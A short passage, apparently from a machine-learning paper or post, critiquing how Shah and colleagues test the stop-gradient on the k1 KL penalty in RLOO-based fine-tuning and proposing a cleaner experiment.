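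Shah and colleagues come closest to testing the stop-gradient when they compare the two placements of $k_1$, since the penalty has the same value in both. But moving the penalty into the reward also multiplies it by the score, includes it in RLOO's baseline and credits early tokens for later penalties. A cleaner test would keep the penalty in the reward and change only whether the software detaches it.
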